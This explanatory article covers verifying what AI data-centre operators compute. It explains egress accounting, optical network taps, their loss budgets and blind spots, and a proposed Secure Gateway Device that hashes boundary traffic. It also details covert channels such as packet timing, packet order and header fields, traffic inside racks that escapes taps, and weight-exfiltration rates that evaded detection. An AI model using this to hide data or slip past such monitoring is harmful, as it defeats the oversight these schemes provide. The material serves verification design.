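# Bounding and explaining the traffic that leaves an AI compute cluster

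## The networks of an AI cluster and the idea of accounting for what leaves

AI compute verification is the practice of checking, from outside, what the operator of a large AI data centre does with its processors. It matters when a rule or treaty covers AI development and the parties do not trust one another. For instance, two states might agree to release powerful models widely only after testing them for dangerous abilities, and each would want some assurance that the other was complying. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say an inspector has to confirm both that the declared uses of large computing clusters are accurate and within the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. They list six largely independent ways to do this, from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes. One is to copy the data that passes between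 AI chips and compare it with what the operator has declared.

In this field, the prover is the party that operates the cluster and must show that its declarations are true. The verifier checks those declarations without trusting the prover. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst case, in which the two are rival states with the best hackers in the world. The prover then distrusts the verifier too, since the verifier might use the inspection to steal customer data or model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A workable scheme has to give the verifier good evidence while disclosing very little.

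One proposal treats the cluster as a closed box. The verifier records everything that crosses the boundary, and every output must follow from the recorded inputs and what the prover declared to be inside. If this works, the verifier doesn't need a full record of the dense traffic among the processors. Whether it can work depends a good deal on how an AI cluster is wired.

### One request and one training step

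A cluster consists of servers, each typically holding eight AI processors, and machines that store data. The front-end network links the cluster to the outside world. The storage network links the servers to the machines that hold datasets and saved models. The back-end network links the processors to one another so that hundreds or thousands can work on a single model. Engineers call front-end traffic "north-south" and traffic inside the data centre "east-west".

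A programmer's AI coding agent sends a request to a model to get its next step. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) describes the route such a request takes through a serving system at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The prompt arrives from outside as text, which the system splits into tokens, units of about four characters. A scheduler assigns the request to one group of processors that reads the prompt (the prefill stage) and another that writes the answer (the decode stage). The system stores intermediate results for every token the model has read, known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This saves a lot of work, because an agent's session can run to hundreds of turns and each turn repeats nearly all of the text before it. In the coding sessions traced in the paper, the average context held 32,700 tokens, of which about 429 were new.

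The cache for the old tokens comes in over the storage network. The prefill processors add the cache for the new tokens and send the completed cache to the decode processors over the back-end network. The decode processors then generate the answer one token at a time, and it leaves over the front-end network. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, research note, April 2026) puts the outgoing data at about 250 bytes per token, nearly all of it formatting around the token. A 400-token answer would therefore be about 100 kilobytes.

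Training widens the gap between the traffic inside a cluster and the traffic that crosses its boundary. In one training step, the processors run a batch of text through the model, work backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the errors (the gradients), add the gradients up and adjust the weights. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case in which eight processors each hold a full copy of a model with 128 million weights and share a batch of 524,288 tokens, or about 2 megabytes of text. Before the weights can change, the eight copies must combine their gradients, and each set of gradients takes up 256 megabytes. A common method passes pieces around a ring, and the total sent among *p* processors is 2(*p* − 1) times the size of one set, or about 3.6 gigabytes in this case. Some 1,700 bytes therefore move among the processors for every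 byte of text that enters. The step only needs to send log entries and monitoring data out of the cluster, though the servers also save a checkpoint, a copy of the model so far, to storage from time to time.

Writers disagree about how to classify storage traffic. Avesani and colleagues count dataset loading and checkpoints as front-end traffic, while Cankaya's research note counts them as east-west. For accounting, the label matters less than whether the storage machines are inside the boundary. If they are outside it, every checkpoint is a large egress transfer.

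A verifier cannot infer what traffic a network carries from its name, and real clusters do not always have three physically separate networks. The cluster in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) has two, one for training communication and the other for datasets, checkpoints and management. DeepSeek's servers have separate network cards for computing and storage, with eight times as much capacity on the computing side in the standard layout. But the DualPath design deliberately sends part of the stored cache across the back-end network, because the storage cards on the prefill servers had become a bottleneck.

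### Why watch the boundary

Looking inside every machine would mean trusting or exhaustively inspecting a great many chips, and Cankaya is pessimistic about that in a working paper. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the trace impurities in its silicon, which leaves no extra circuitry for an inspector to find. Links inside a server are also hard to inspect. Avesani and colleagues note that inspecting them directly takes specialised hardware, and that proprietary links expose little of their low-level workings. The back-end cables between servers are easier to reach, but they carry far more data than the outside link, and those data are gradients and other arrays of numbers that mean little without a record of what the processors were computing. The front-end network, by contrast, carries prompts and answers.

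Another reason to focus on front-end traffic is that anyone who runs a secret job on a monitored cluster has to get instructions in and results out. Cankaya concludes in a research note that if a verifier could capture and screen this traffic perfectly, no other taps would be necessary. This is persuasive for work that depends on a steady stream of output, such as secretly serving a model to many users, but less so where a small output is enough. A secret training experiment might take weeks of computing and yield one line about which method worked better. A model trained in secret could also sit in storage for months without producing any egress, which is one reason the verifier needs a declaration of the cluster's contents as well as a record of its traffic.

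A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a link for inspection. On a fibre link, an optical splitter can do the copying. It is a passive part that diverts a fixed share of the light, perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, into a second fibre. To keep the contents private, the tap sends the verifier only a hash commitment, a short fingerprint that later proves the data has not changed, without revealing it. The prover keeps the data. When the verifier challenges a fingerprint, the prover feeds the matching data into a sealed system on the site. This system performs a recomputation, which means it runs the declared computation again and checks that the result agrees with the recorded output.

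### The accounting equation

The rule in Cankaya's research note is that egress "must be explainable by ingress traffic plus declared cluster state". As an equation in words:

> egress = what ingress and the declared starting state determine + an unexplained residual

The equation constrains only what leaves, because users can type anything into a prompt and no check on incoming text can rule out hidden instructions. The declared starting state has to include the model weights, the software, the stored files and the seed of the random-number generator. The seed is needed because a language model usually picks each token partly by chance, and without a fixed seed the verifier could not tell a chance pick from a deliberate one. Cankaya's working paper adds a running log of how many requests the processors handled together, because that number affects how the arithmetic rounds.

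Some outgoing data will not follow from any of this. A server's temperature reading is one example, and a timestamp precise to the nanosecond is another. Suppose a dishonest prover could set a field to any of 2ⁿ values without contradicting anything the verifier can recompute. The field then has *n* free bits. Multiplying the free bits per event by the number of such events per second, and adding up over every kind of event, gives the size of the residual:

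> residual (bits per second) = Σ (free bits per event × events per second)

An invented cluster shows how the sum behaves.

| Kind of event | Events per second | Free bits per event | Residual, bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated token | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Identifier and time on each answer | 200 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Server status report | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Total | | | 10,000 |

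The hundredth of a bit per token covers the rare cases where it cannot be determined by recomputation which of two tokens the model should have produced. At 250 bytes per token, the answers alone are 200 megabits a second, so the residual is about one part in 20,000 of the traffic. Half of the residual comes from the status reports, though they are a trivial share of the volume. If the prover agreed to cut each report to 10 free bits and send a tenth as many reports, their contribution would fall from 5,000 bits a second to 50. The sum omits choices that don't belong to a single event, such as the order in which messages leave. Ten messages that can leave in any order add about 22 free bits, unless the two sides fix the order in advance.

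These figures are capacities, the most that a dishonest prover could send. Whether 10,000 bits a second is a lot depends on what the verifier wants to protect. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take some 25 years to leak, and a 256-bit encryption key about a fortieth of a second. Experiments on real models show a similar difference between large and small secrets. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that recomputing one open model's outputs left less than 0.5 per cent of the information in them free, which would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. The same kind of check protects small secrets less well. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), some attacks that sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses.

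Secretly serving a model to users falls between these extremes. In a research note, Cankaya considers a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 processors that produces about 100 million tokens a second, and calculates that smuggling out 0.1 per cent of those tokens would take 1.6 to 3.2 megabits a second.

### Complete, bounded, explained

A prover who says that a cluster's traffic is accounted for could mean any of three things. The record may be complete, meaning that the verifier watches every path out of the cluster. The traffic may be bounded, meaning that there is a limit on how much can leave in a given time. Or the traffic may be explained, meaning that recomputation from the inputs and the declared contents reproduces what left. People easily confuse these three properties, but each can hold while another fails.

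A room of eight servers might have a single fibre to the outside, which the verifier taps. A device limits the fibre to one megabit a second, and data has no other way out. If the prover encrypts everything with keys that nobody can recover afterwards, the verifier has a complete record of the bounded traffic but can't explain any of it. The residual could then be as large as the full megabit a second.

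Suppose instead that the traffic is neither encrypted nor limited, and the prover copies a one-terabyte model to a second site. The copy matches the fingerprint of a model on the declared list, so the record is complete and every byte is explained, but nothing bounds the traffic. If the file had been some other model, a recomputation a week later would have exposed the mismatch long after the weights had left the cluster.

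In the last version, the limit is back and everything on the fibre is reproducible, but a second cable runs from a maintenance port to the office next door, and nobody records its traffic. The checks on the fibre all succeed but provide almost no information about what left the room.

The three properties partly support one another. The residual cannot exceed the total volume, so an enforced cap limits it even when recomputation fails completely. Neither a cap nor recomputation covers a path that the verifier has missed, so Cankaya's working paper assumes completeness, meaning that the prover can communicate with the monitored machines only across the tapped link.

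In addition to compute and storage networks, the reference design in NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* has an in-band network for users, job scheduling and connections to outside code and data, and an out-of-band network that reaches the management ports of servers, switches and power units. The last two share one physical Ethernet network and are separated only by configuration. Both also have routes to the customer's wider network, so data could leave through a port meant for servicing a machine. A shared exit gives the verifier fewer cables to watch, since the design recommends at least two 100-gigabit links at the edge. Cankaya still prefers physically separate networks, arguing in a research note that a wire's position is stronger evidence than the labels in a packet.

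Even a room with no stray cables can leak a little data. Radio emission from memory is among the fastest demonstrated channels out of an isolated computer, and in the laboratory it carried about 1,000 bits a second over three metres, according to the same note. That rate is negligible compared with a fibre's, but it is a tenth of the residual in the invented cluster above.

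## A 256-processor unit: why the training fabric is harder to tap than the outside link

Operators usually build a large cluster by repeating one standard unit. Cankaya analyses a unit that the server maker Supermicro sells, with 32 servers and 256 NVIDIA H100 processors. xAI's first Colossus data centre uses the same design and has about 200,000 processors, or just under 800 units. One unit is small enough to work through by hand, and it has most of the features that make the back-end network hard to tap.

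### What crosses the outside link

Cankaya starts from figures that DeepSeek published for serving its own models. An eight-processor server generated about 14,800 tokens a second when decoding. A server doing prefill took in about 73,700 tokens a second, including tokens whose results were already cached. DeepSeek ran 18 decoding servers alongside four prefill servers. In the same proportions, a unit of 32 servers would have about 26 for decoding and six for prefill.

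> 26 servers × 14,800 tokens per second ≈ 385,000 tokens per second
>
> 385,000 tokens per second × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second ≈ 0.77 gigabits per second

Prompts add little traffic because each one arrives in one piece, while each token of the answer is sent separately with its own overhead. Six servers, each reading 73,700 tokens a second at about four bytes a token, need only 1.8 megabytes a second for prompts.

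This estimate covers only the answers, not administrators' logins, software downloads or monitoring, and assumes the unit is fully busy writing text. In Cankaya's tests, a fast image model produced about 300 times as much data per processor-hour as a language model, though most of that difference disappears once the 250 bytes per token are counted. Cankaya allows for a 100-fold error when estimating the cost of taps, and even then the outside link remains easy to monitor. At 0.77 gigabits a second, a day of answers comes to about 8 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

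### What the training fabric can carry

In the back-end network, leaf switches connect to the servers, spine switches join the leaves, and, in a bigger cluster, core switches join the spines of different units. Cankaya gives each unit eight 64-port spine switches running at 400 gigabits a second per port, and multiplies these figures to get 204.8 terabits a second for traffic between units. That calculation uses 512 ports, but the same note counts only 256 fibres to tap.

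NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for clusters of the same kind, gives component counts that explain the difference. A cluster of 16 units has 128 spine switches and 4,096 cables between spine and core, or eight switches and 256 cables per unit. The other 256 ports on those eight switches connect to the leaf switches.

> 256 cables × 400 gigabits per second = 102.4 terabits per second in each direction

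So 204.8 terabits a second is the right total if it counts both directions. The one-way figure, 102.4 terabits a second, also equals 256 processors times 400 gigabits a second for each processor's network link, so every processor could send to another unit at full speed at once. A standalone unit has no links to other units. Supermicro lists four spine switches for it, and all 256 of their ports connect to the leaf switches.

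A 400-gigabit link is rarely a single strand of fibre. Cisco (2026) sells one type of transceiver, the module that turns electrical signals into light, that spreads the signal over four pairs of fibres. Another type puts four colours of light on one pair. The 256 links therefore contain 2,048 strands with the first type and 512 with the second, and a verifier who wants to copy traffic in both directions needs a splitter on every strand. In *Thor Ultra NIC for AI and HPC Network Infrastructures*, the Broadcom engineer Shah (2026) describes a newer network card that can spread packets over as many as eight parallel networks, so a copy of one link may hold only fragments of a transfer.

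The training fabric can carry 102.4 terabits of outgoing traffic, compared with 0.77 gigabits on the outside link, a ratio of about 133,000 to one. (The 204.8-terabit figure would double the ratio, but it counts traffic in both directions.) The comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets a capacity against an estimated load. But even if the fabric ran at a tenth of its capacity and the outside link carried 100 times Cankaya's estimate, the ratio would still be 133 to one.

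The gap is this large because the processors exchange intermediate calculations with each other, while only the results leave the building. For each 250-byte token that the unit can write, its links to other units could carry 33 megabytes. Recording all the outgoing back-end traffic at capacity would take 1.1 exabytes a day, enough to fill more than a million one-terabyte drives. Cankaya therefore proposes sampling this traffic at random and recording everything only at the boundary.

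### Splitting the light

Even sampling the traffic requires a splitter on the link, and the receiver at the far end can tolerate only a limited loss of light. Engineers measure this loss in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of input power to output power, so a loss of three decibels is about half the light. Decibels are convenient because the losses along a link can be added together.

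Cisco allows a loss of 3 decibels on its four-pair single-mode link. Single-mode fibre has a core so narrow that light can take only one path through it. A splitter that leaves 90 per cent of the light on the live link causes a loss of 0.46 decibels in theory, and Cankaya adds 0.2 for imperfections and 0.1 for two splices. The total of 0.76 is close to the maximum of 0.8 in an older Net Optics manual for such splitters.

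For example, a 100-metre link through two patch panels, the frames where technicians plug cables together, has four connectors. They lose 0.35 decibels each, or 1.4 in all, and the fibre loses another 0.04. The splitter brings the total loss to 2.2 decibels, which leaves a margin of 0.8 within the 3.0 allowed. The link works, but Cankaya calls any margin between 0.5 and 1.5 decibels marginal. If the connectors reflect too much light, the allowance falls to 2.7 and the margin to 0.5.

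Multimode fibre has a wider core and works with cheaper lasers. Its light takes many paths of slightly different length, which blurs the signal over distance. Cisco allows only 1.9 decibels of loss on the multimode version of the same link. The table uses Cankaya's component losses and Cisco's limits.

| Link | Connectors | Margin without a tap, dB | Margin with 10% diverted, dB | Margin with 5% diverted, dB |
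|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-mode, 100 m | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| Single-mode, 100 m | 2 | 2.26 | 1.50 | 1.74 |
| Multimode, 50 m | 4 | 0.35 | −0.41 | −0.17 |
| Multimode, 50 m | 2 | 1.05 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

A tapped multimode link fails if it runs through ordinary patch panels. It works only if the cable runs directly between the two machines and the splitter diverts no more than 5 per cent of the light. Even that may be optimistic, because the Net Optics manual allows up to 1.3 decibels of loss for a multimode splitter that diverts 10 per cent.

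Diverting less light protects the live link but leaves the verifier with a dimmer copy. A typical transmitter sends 1 to 2 milliwatts down each fibre, so a 10 per cent tap receives roughly 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts. The good laboratory receiver that Cankaya cites needs about 0.11 milliwatts, so a 10 per cent tap supplies enough light from all but the weakest transmitters. A 5 per cent tap needs a more sensitive kind of detector, already common in long-distance equipment. At double the signalling rate, the best published receiver of the ordinary kind needs about 0.33 milliwatts, so even a 10 per cent tap requires a more sensitive detector or an amplifier. No suitable amplifier exists at the wavelength that multimode links use.

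A calculation for one healthy link is also weak evidence about a whole fleet. Cankaya points to measurements from Meta's data centres in which received power varied widely and some links were already close to failing. Splitters would cause a few of these to fail, and a cluster the size of Colossus would need about 1.6 million splitters if it used four-pair cables throughout. A single brief interruption can stall a training job that depends on all its processors. An operator might also fear that the verifier could send light back into the network through the tap, but NEOX Networks (2024) sells taps with an optical isolator that blocks almost all light in the reverse direction.

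Google's processors, called TPUs, pose a separate difficulty. The fibres inside a group of TPUs carry light of the same colour in both directions at once, so a device called a circulator has to separate the two directions at each end. The circulators lose some light, and so do the optical switches that Google routes these fibres through, which redirect the beams without turning them into electrical signals. This leaves little of the loss budget for a splitter. Google could convert to separate fibres for each direction, but that would double the number of switches it needs, and it adopted two-way fibre to avoid that expense.

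### Copper, delay and encryption

At distances under three to five metres, copper is cheaper than fibre, and most of the fastest links are copper. Supermicro lists two speeds for each processor in a Blackwell Ultra server: 1.8 terabytes a second over NVLink, NVIDIA's proprietary link between processors, and 800 gigabits a second through its network card. Measured in one direction, NVLink is nine times as fast as the network card.

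No passive part can divert a share of an electrical signal at these speeds. The signal may lose up to 45 decibels, a factor of about 30,000, by the end of a copper link, and a processing chip has to reconstruct it before anyone can read the bits. A copper tap would therefore have to receive the data and send it on again. Baker and colleagues are even less optimistic about tapping single processors, because the designer would have to modify proprietary links, or memory in the same package as the processor.

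A retimer, a chip that cleans up and resends a weakened signal, adds about 60 nanoseconds of delay at current speeds and probably more at the next. Cankaya counts this as significant, but the effect on text generation looks modest. If a model has 100 layers with two exchanges per layer, and each exchange passes through two retimers, the added delay would be 24 microseconds per token, while a token normally takes 10 to 100 milliseconds. A device that held each exchange for 10 microseconds to inspect it would add far more, 2 milliseconds per token. At the outside link, a tap can delay an entire answer by 2 milliseconds and few users would notice, which leaves room there for a device that rewrites and re-times the traffic.

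Encryption is a smaller obstacle for now. Cankaya says most leading AI computing runs on unencrypted internal networks, and that Google, Amazon and AMD processors are among those that don't encrypt the links between chips. NVIDIA is moving towards encrypting everything. Encryption is also spreading as an option in network cards. For example, the Broadcom card Shah describes can encrypt data passing through it.

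Whether a recorded sample can be checked then depends on who holds the encryption keys. With ordinary encryption, the server's operator holds them and can keep them until a sealed checking system needs to decrypt the sample. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that hides data even from the machine's owner, also hides its keys from the operator. If it discards them after a session, nobody can decrypt the recording. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving this protection off in regular operation, or disclosing keys in a limited way where the hardware permits. Customers who chose it to guard against a dishonest operator would lose some of that protection. Cankaya replies that a record of everything leaving the building would also expose an operator who stole their data, although only after the theft.

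### Traffic that never reaches the tap

Even a perfect tap records only the traffic that passes it. The eight processors inside each H100 server communicate over NVLink. Traffic between two processors on the same leaf switch doesn't have to pass through a spine switch, and traffic within a unit doesn't have to pass through the core. If the verifier taps the 256 links from spine to core, it will therefore record nothing from a training run that uses only one unit. Tapping the links between leaf and spine would catch more of the traffic, and Cankaya considers this the lowest practical level to tap in most data centres.

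The standard block has since changed, and it now hides more of the traffic. NVIDIA's current racks join 72 processors with copper, so work that once crossed optical links between nine servers can now stay inside one cabinet. These racks are common, and EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) reports that analysts at the bank Nomura expected about 60,000 of them in 2026, which would hold 4.3 million processors. Each rack has a large connection to the rest of the cluster. In Cisco's reference design for the GB300 version, 72 links of 400 gigabits go to each of two parallel networks. But a job that fits in the rack can leave all 144 links idle.

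Many jobs fit in a single rack. According to Cankaya, an earlier version of the rack, the GB200, has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model several times over. A rack could serve such a model without sending anything to its neighbours, and only the prompts and answers would have to cross the outside link.

Cankaya also warns of a copper rack called NVL576, which "could pretrain what we consider 'frontier' today in a single rack". No such rack is in use in late 2026, and the name's meaning has changed. When NVIDIA presented the rack in 2025, it counted each piece of silicon as a processor. Lockwood, who examined the prototype on display, worked out that each package would contain four pieces, so the rack would hold 144 packages in one cabinet. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) relays a report by the analysis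 firm SemiAnalysis that the 144-package rack is delayed by more than a year because of trouble manufacturing its central circuit board. NVIDIA replied only that its roadmap was intact. NVL576 now refers to a system of eight racks joined by optical links, and this system will probably also come late or in small numbers.

Google's groups of TPUs, called pods, are much larger than any of this. They already exceeded 9,000 processors when Cankaya wrote, and Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives 9,600 for a pod of the newest training version, the TPU 8t. Each TPU 8t can exchange 19.2 terabits a second with others in its pod but only 400 gigabits a second with anything outside it, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. Fibre connects parts of a pod, but it is the two-way kind, which leaves little light for a splitter.

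The rated speed of one of these units determines how much training could stay inside it. The table assumes a 100-day run at 40 per cent of the rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic.

| Unit | Processor packages | Rated speed, 10¹⁸ operations per second | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 unit | 256 | 0.5 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| GB300 rack | 72 | 0.36 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Rubin rack (2026) | 72 | 1.2 | 4 × 10²⁴ |
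| NVL576 as planned in 2025 | 144 | 5 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | 60 | 2 × 10²⁶ |

The speeds of the GB300 rack and the planned NVL576 are NVIDIA's claims, as reported by Data Center Dynamics. TechRadar's *Megawatt-class AI server racks may well become the norm before 2030* gives only a 4-bit speed for the Rubin rack, so the table uses a third of that speed, the ratio in NVIDIA's plans for the NVL576. For the TPU pod, the table uses half of Google's 4-bit figure. The Rubin and TPU rows could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

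DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model when it was released in December 2024, has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. On these assumptions, one Rubin rack could repeat that run in about 80 days, and the TPU pod could do it in less than two. In 100 days the pod could perform about 20 times the 10²⁵ operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

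How serious the blind spot is therefore depends on the hardware and the rule. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months. A single rack of 72 is well below that threshold, and a developer who wanted to use thousands of these processors would ordinarily have to send gradients between racks, where a tap could record them. A pod of 9,600 TPUs is above the threshold by itself. Taps on the links between pods would record nothing of a run inside one, so the verifier would have to rely on the front-end and storage networks.

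### What could make the fabric easier to tap

The move towards single-mode fibre helps the verifier. Multimode fibre's range shrinks as speeds rise, and standards bodies are concentrating on single-mode for the next generation of links, at 1.6 terabits a second. Operators are therefore replacing multimode links, which are the hardest to split, for reasons unrelated to verification. Cankaya estimates that choosing suitable transceivers when ordering a cluster would add about 0.1 per cent to its total cost, compared with about 1 per cent for replacing them afterwards. Only one level of the network needs these transceivers. However, the faster links need more light at the receiver, which offsets some of single-mode's advantage.

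Optics may eventually replace some of the copper. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe plans for the NVL576 and a larger successor in which light carries part of the NVLink traffic that now runs over copper. The optical parts sit beside the switch chip, not in modules that a technician can unplug. Fibre between the racks would again provide a place for a splitter, but traffic within a rack would remain on copper.

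The verifier needs a manufacturer's help to tap that traffic. A switch chip already holds the data in digital form, and its maker could add a port that copies a sample of it. Cankaya expects the port to take up little space on the chip and add no delay to the live traffic, but adding it requires a new chip, and only the maker can modify its proprietary design. Retimer makers could expose a copy in the same way, but with the extra delay. Cankaya expects either option to take at least a year before manufacturing begins.

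With such a port, a verifier could sample work that never leaves the rack, including a model split across its 72 processors. The verifier would also have to trust the chip to copy everything it carries, which is hard if the manufacturer is based in the prover's country. The problem is more direct for TPUs because Google both designs the processors and runs the data centres, so if Google is the prover, it would also be the manufacturer asked to build the tap.

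## Recording everything at the boundary: the Secure Gateway Device

The outside link carries little enough traffic to record in full. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes running every cable between a cluster and the outside world through a Secure Gateway Device. The device overwrites the parts of each packet that recomputation could never check and sends the verifier a hash of the rest, which the verifier can challenge later. The design is for a cluster that serves a language model to outside customers.

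### The route of a packet

A customer's prompt reaches the data centre encrypted. A gateway server at the edge decrypts it, and the readable prompt then passes through the device to the processors. The answer takes the same route in reverse, so the device handles it before the server encrypts it. This order helps the verifier because encryption uses random-looking values that could hide a message, and the server that generates them gets nothing from the processors except what the device has let out.

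If the operator encrypts its internal links as well, the device has to hash encrypted data and the prover must keep the keys. A dishonest prover could hide a message in the choice of keys, so the two sides might have to generate them jointly.

A packet has a payload, such as a piece of the answer, and headers that specify where and in what order to deliver it. Some header values are arbitrary. When a server opens a connection, it picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, which gives it roughly 15 bits it can set freely. It also picks a 32-bit starting number for counting the data it sends. Recomputing the answer can't show whether these values carry hidden data, so the device overwrites them. It fills padding with zeros and the other arbitrary fields with random values. It also keeps a table of the changes, about 200 bytes per connection, so that replies still reach the right program. Security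 researchers call this kind of device an active warden.

Packet timing can also carry information. The warden holds packets for about 10 milliseconds and then releases them at full speed, which erases the gaps between them. The prover could still vary the number of packets in each 10-millisecond window. A 100-gigabit link has room for about 625,000 packets of 200 bytes per window, so the count can carry up to 19 bits, or about 1,900 bits a second.

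The order of the packets is a bigger problem, because the prover controls many conversations at once. If a window held 1,000 packets from 1,000 conversations, their order could carry about 8,500 bits per window, or 850,000 bits a second. The warden would therefore send a fixed number of packets per connection in each window, in an order it chooses, presumably adding filler when a connection is idle. The prover could still signal by opening and closing connections, or by cutting an answer short and blaming a hardware fault. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that faults at a normal rate could carry only about 1,000 bits a day from a cluster of 200,000 processors.

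A hash processor then computes one hash for the payloads of a group of packets. It leaves out the headers because operators rarely keep them, and nobody could reproduce a hash that included a lost header. The hash travels to the verifier on a separate fibre.

### Checking chips that one side distrusts

The hash processor belongs to the verifier, and it reads the prover's data in plain text. The prover needs to know that the processor sends out only hashes, and the verifier needs to know that the warden overwrites the headers. A chip that both sides trusted would solve both problems, but Cankaya notes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and failed.

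The design relies on optical splitters, which are pieces of glass without any circuits and so are much easier to inspect than chips. One splitter, on the fibre to the verifier, gives the prover a copy of every hash. The prover can compute the same hashes from the original data and would detect even one altered bit. The hash processor might still signal through the timing of its hashes, so they pass through a re-timer that the prover controls. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the re-timer hasn't changed the hashes.

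Some header values must be random, even though fixed ones would be easy to check, because an outsider who could predict a connection's starting number might hijack the connection. If one side chose the values alone, it could hide messages in them, so each side has a machine pick a number and send the other side a hash of it. Once both hashes have arrived, the machines reveal the numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. The machines prepare these values in bulk and the warden must use them in order, so both sides can spot a wrong value by watching the warden's output through splitters.

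The splitters detect cheating but don't prevent it, since a packet with a wrong value has already left by the time anyone notices. That is enough against a prover who must avoid being caught, but it would not stop one who was about to abandon the agreement anyway.

An earlier proposal, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), relied more on shared hardware. Network equipment and enclosures would commit to all of a cluster's traffic, an arrangement Cankaya and colleagues call "digital perimeters". Both sides would inspect the new equipment or produce it together, perhaps in an older type of chip factory, and the checks would run in a neutral data centre they had built jointly. The Secure Gateway Device also commits to the traffic but doesn't need a jointly trusted chip to do so.

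### Challenging a hash

Cankaya and colleagues illustrate a challenge with two prompts whose answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. Each token leaves in its own packet, and the device computes one hash for every 150 packets. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the other 40. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the prover looks up the two prompts and sends them to a secure checking facility along with the recorded answers. The facility runs the model again, cuts the output into the same 150 packets and hashes them. A match confirms that the declared computation produces the packets that left the building.

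The size of the group is a compromise between storage and recomputation. With one hash per packet, the verifier must store an enormous number of hashes, but each challenge requires very little recomputation. A single hash for a whole month would take up almost no space, but each challenge would require a month of recomputation.

Both sides also have to trust the checking facility. In his working paper, Cankaya proposes that each side supply its own computers and cross-check the results. In the blog post *If you can't trust then verify*, which restates the scheme as the "Glass Perimeter", the two sets of computers sit in a sealed room at the data centre, and only a signed verdict leaves the room.

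The verifier doesn't have to challenge every hash. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges will find at least one false record with this probability:

> 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With 3,200 challenges, the verifier has a 96 per cent chance of catching a prover who falsifies one record in 1,000, whatever the size of the cluster. But a larger cluster can send out more data in false records before one is detected. A cluster of 100,000 processors writing 200 million tokens a second would generate about 1.3 million hashes a second, with each hash covering 150 packets. If one record in a million were false, there would be more than one false record every second, each with room for 30 kilobytes. At 10,000 challenges a day, the verifier would need 100 days on average to find the first false record, and about 350 gigabytes could have left by then.

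Hashes can also reveal more than the prover would like. If the formatting around it is predictable, a packet with a single token has only about 200,000 possible contents, so the verifier could hash them all and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could recover sequences of up to about seven tokens of ordinary prose in a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

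### Costs, precedents and prototypes

In his research note, Cankaya estimates that the boundary taps for a data centre the size of Colossus would cost $885,000, just under 0.01 per cent of the site's estimated cost of $9.3 billion. This covers 300 transceivers at $450 each and 150 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) at $5,000 each. FPGAs are chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The estimate allows for 100 times as much traffic as the answers alone would create.

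Storage costs more than the taps. For 100,000 processors, half the number in Colossus, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover would have to keep 1,260 petabytes a year on about 45,000 hard drives. The drives would cost €22.5 million, around 0.5 per cent of half the price of Colossus. The verifier would need another 200 petabytes if the device hashed every packet separately. Both storage estimates are deliberately pessimistic. Most of the prover's stored data is formatting that it could regenerate, and using one hash per 100 packets would cut the verifier's storage to 2 petabytes.

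However, the 100-fold allowance in the price of the taps does not apply to storage. At that level of traffic, a year's record for Colossus would require more than €4 billion worth of drives, so the prover would have to regenerate most of the data on demand or keep it for a much shorter time.

Stock exchanges already use taps to keep records of this kind. Deutsche Börse, which runs the German stock exchange, has disclosed that it uses dozens of FPGA-based devices to capture and time-stamp traffic from trading firms with servers in its data centre. Regulators require complete records because some traders try to hide what they do. Similar devices handle links of up to 400 gigabits a second. This is good evidence that complete capture works at the necessary speed, but an exchange can buy a device it trusts and doesn't have to convince traders that their data stays confidential. The exchange's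 devices also only copy the traffic. Other researchers have built active wardens for 100-gigabit links, but always assumed that one party could be trusted to run them.

Nobody had built the complete device when the paper came out in April 2026. The team had simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits a second, while a cluster of 100,000 processors would send roughly 320 gigabits a second, about 8,000 times as much. The simulation's speed is weak evidence of how fast dedicated hardware would be, and the simulation couldn't test the optics or the resistance to tampering.

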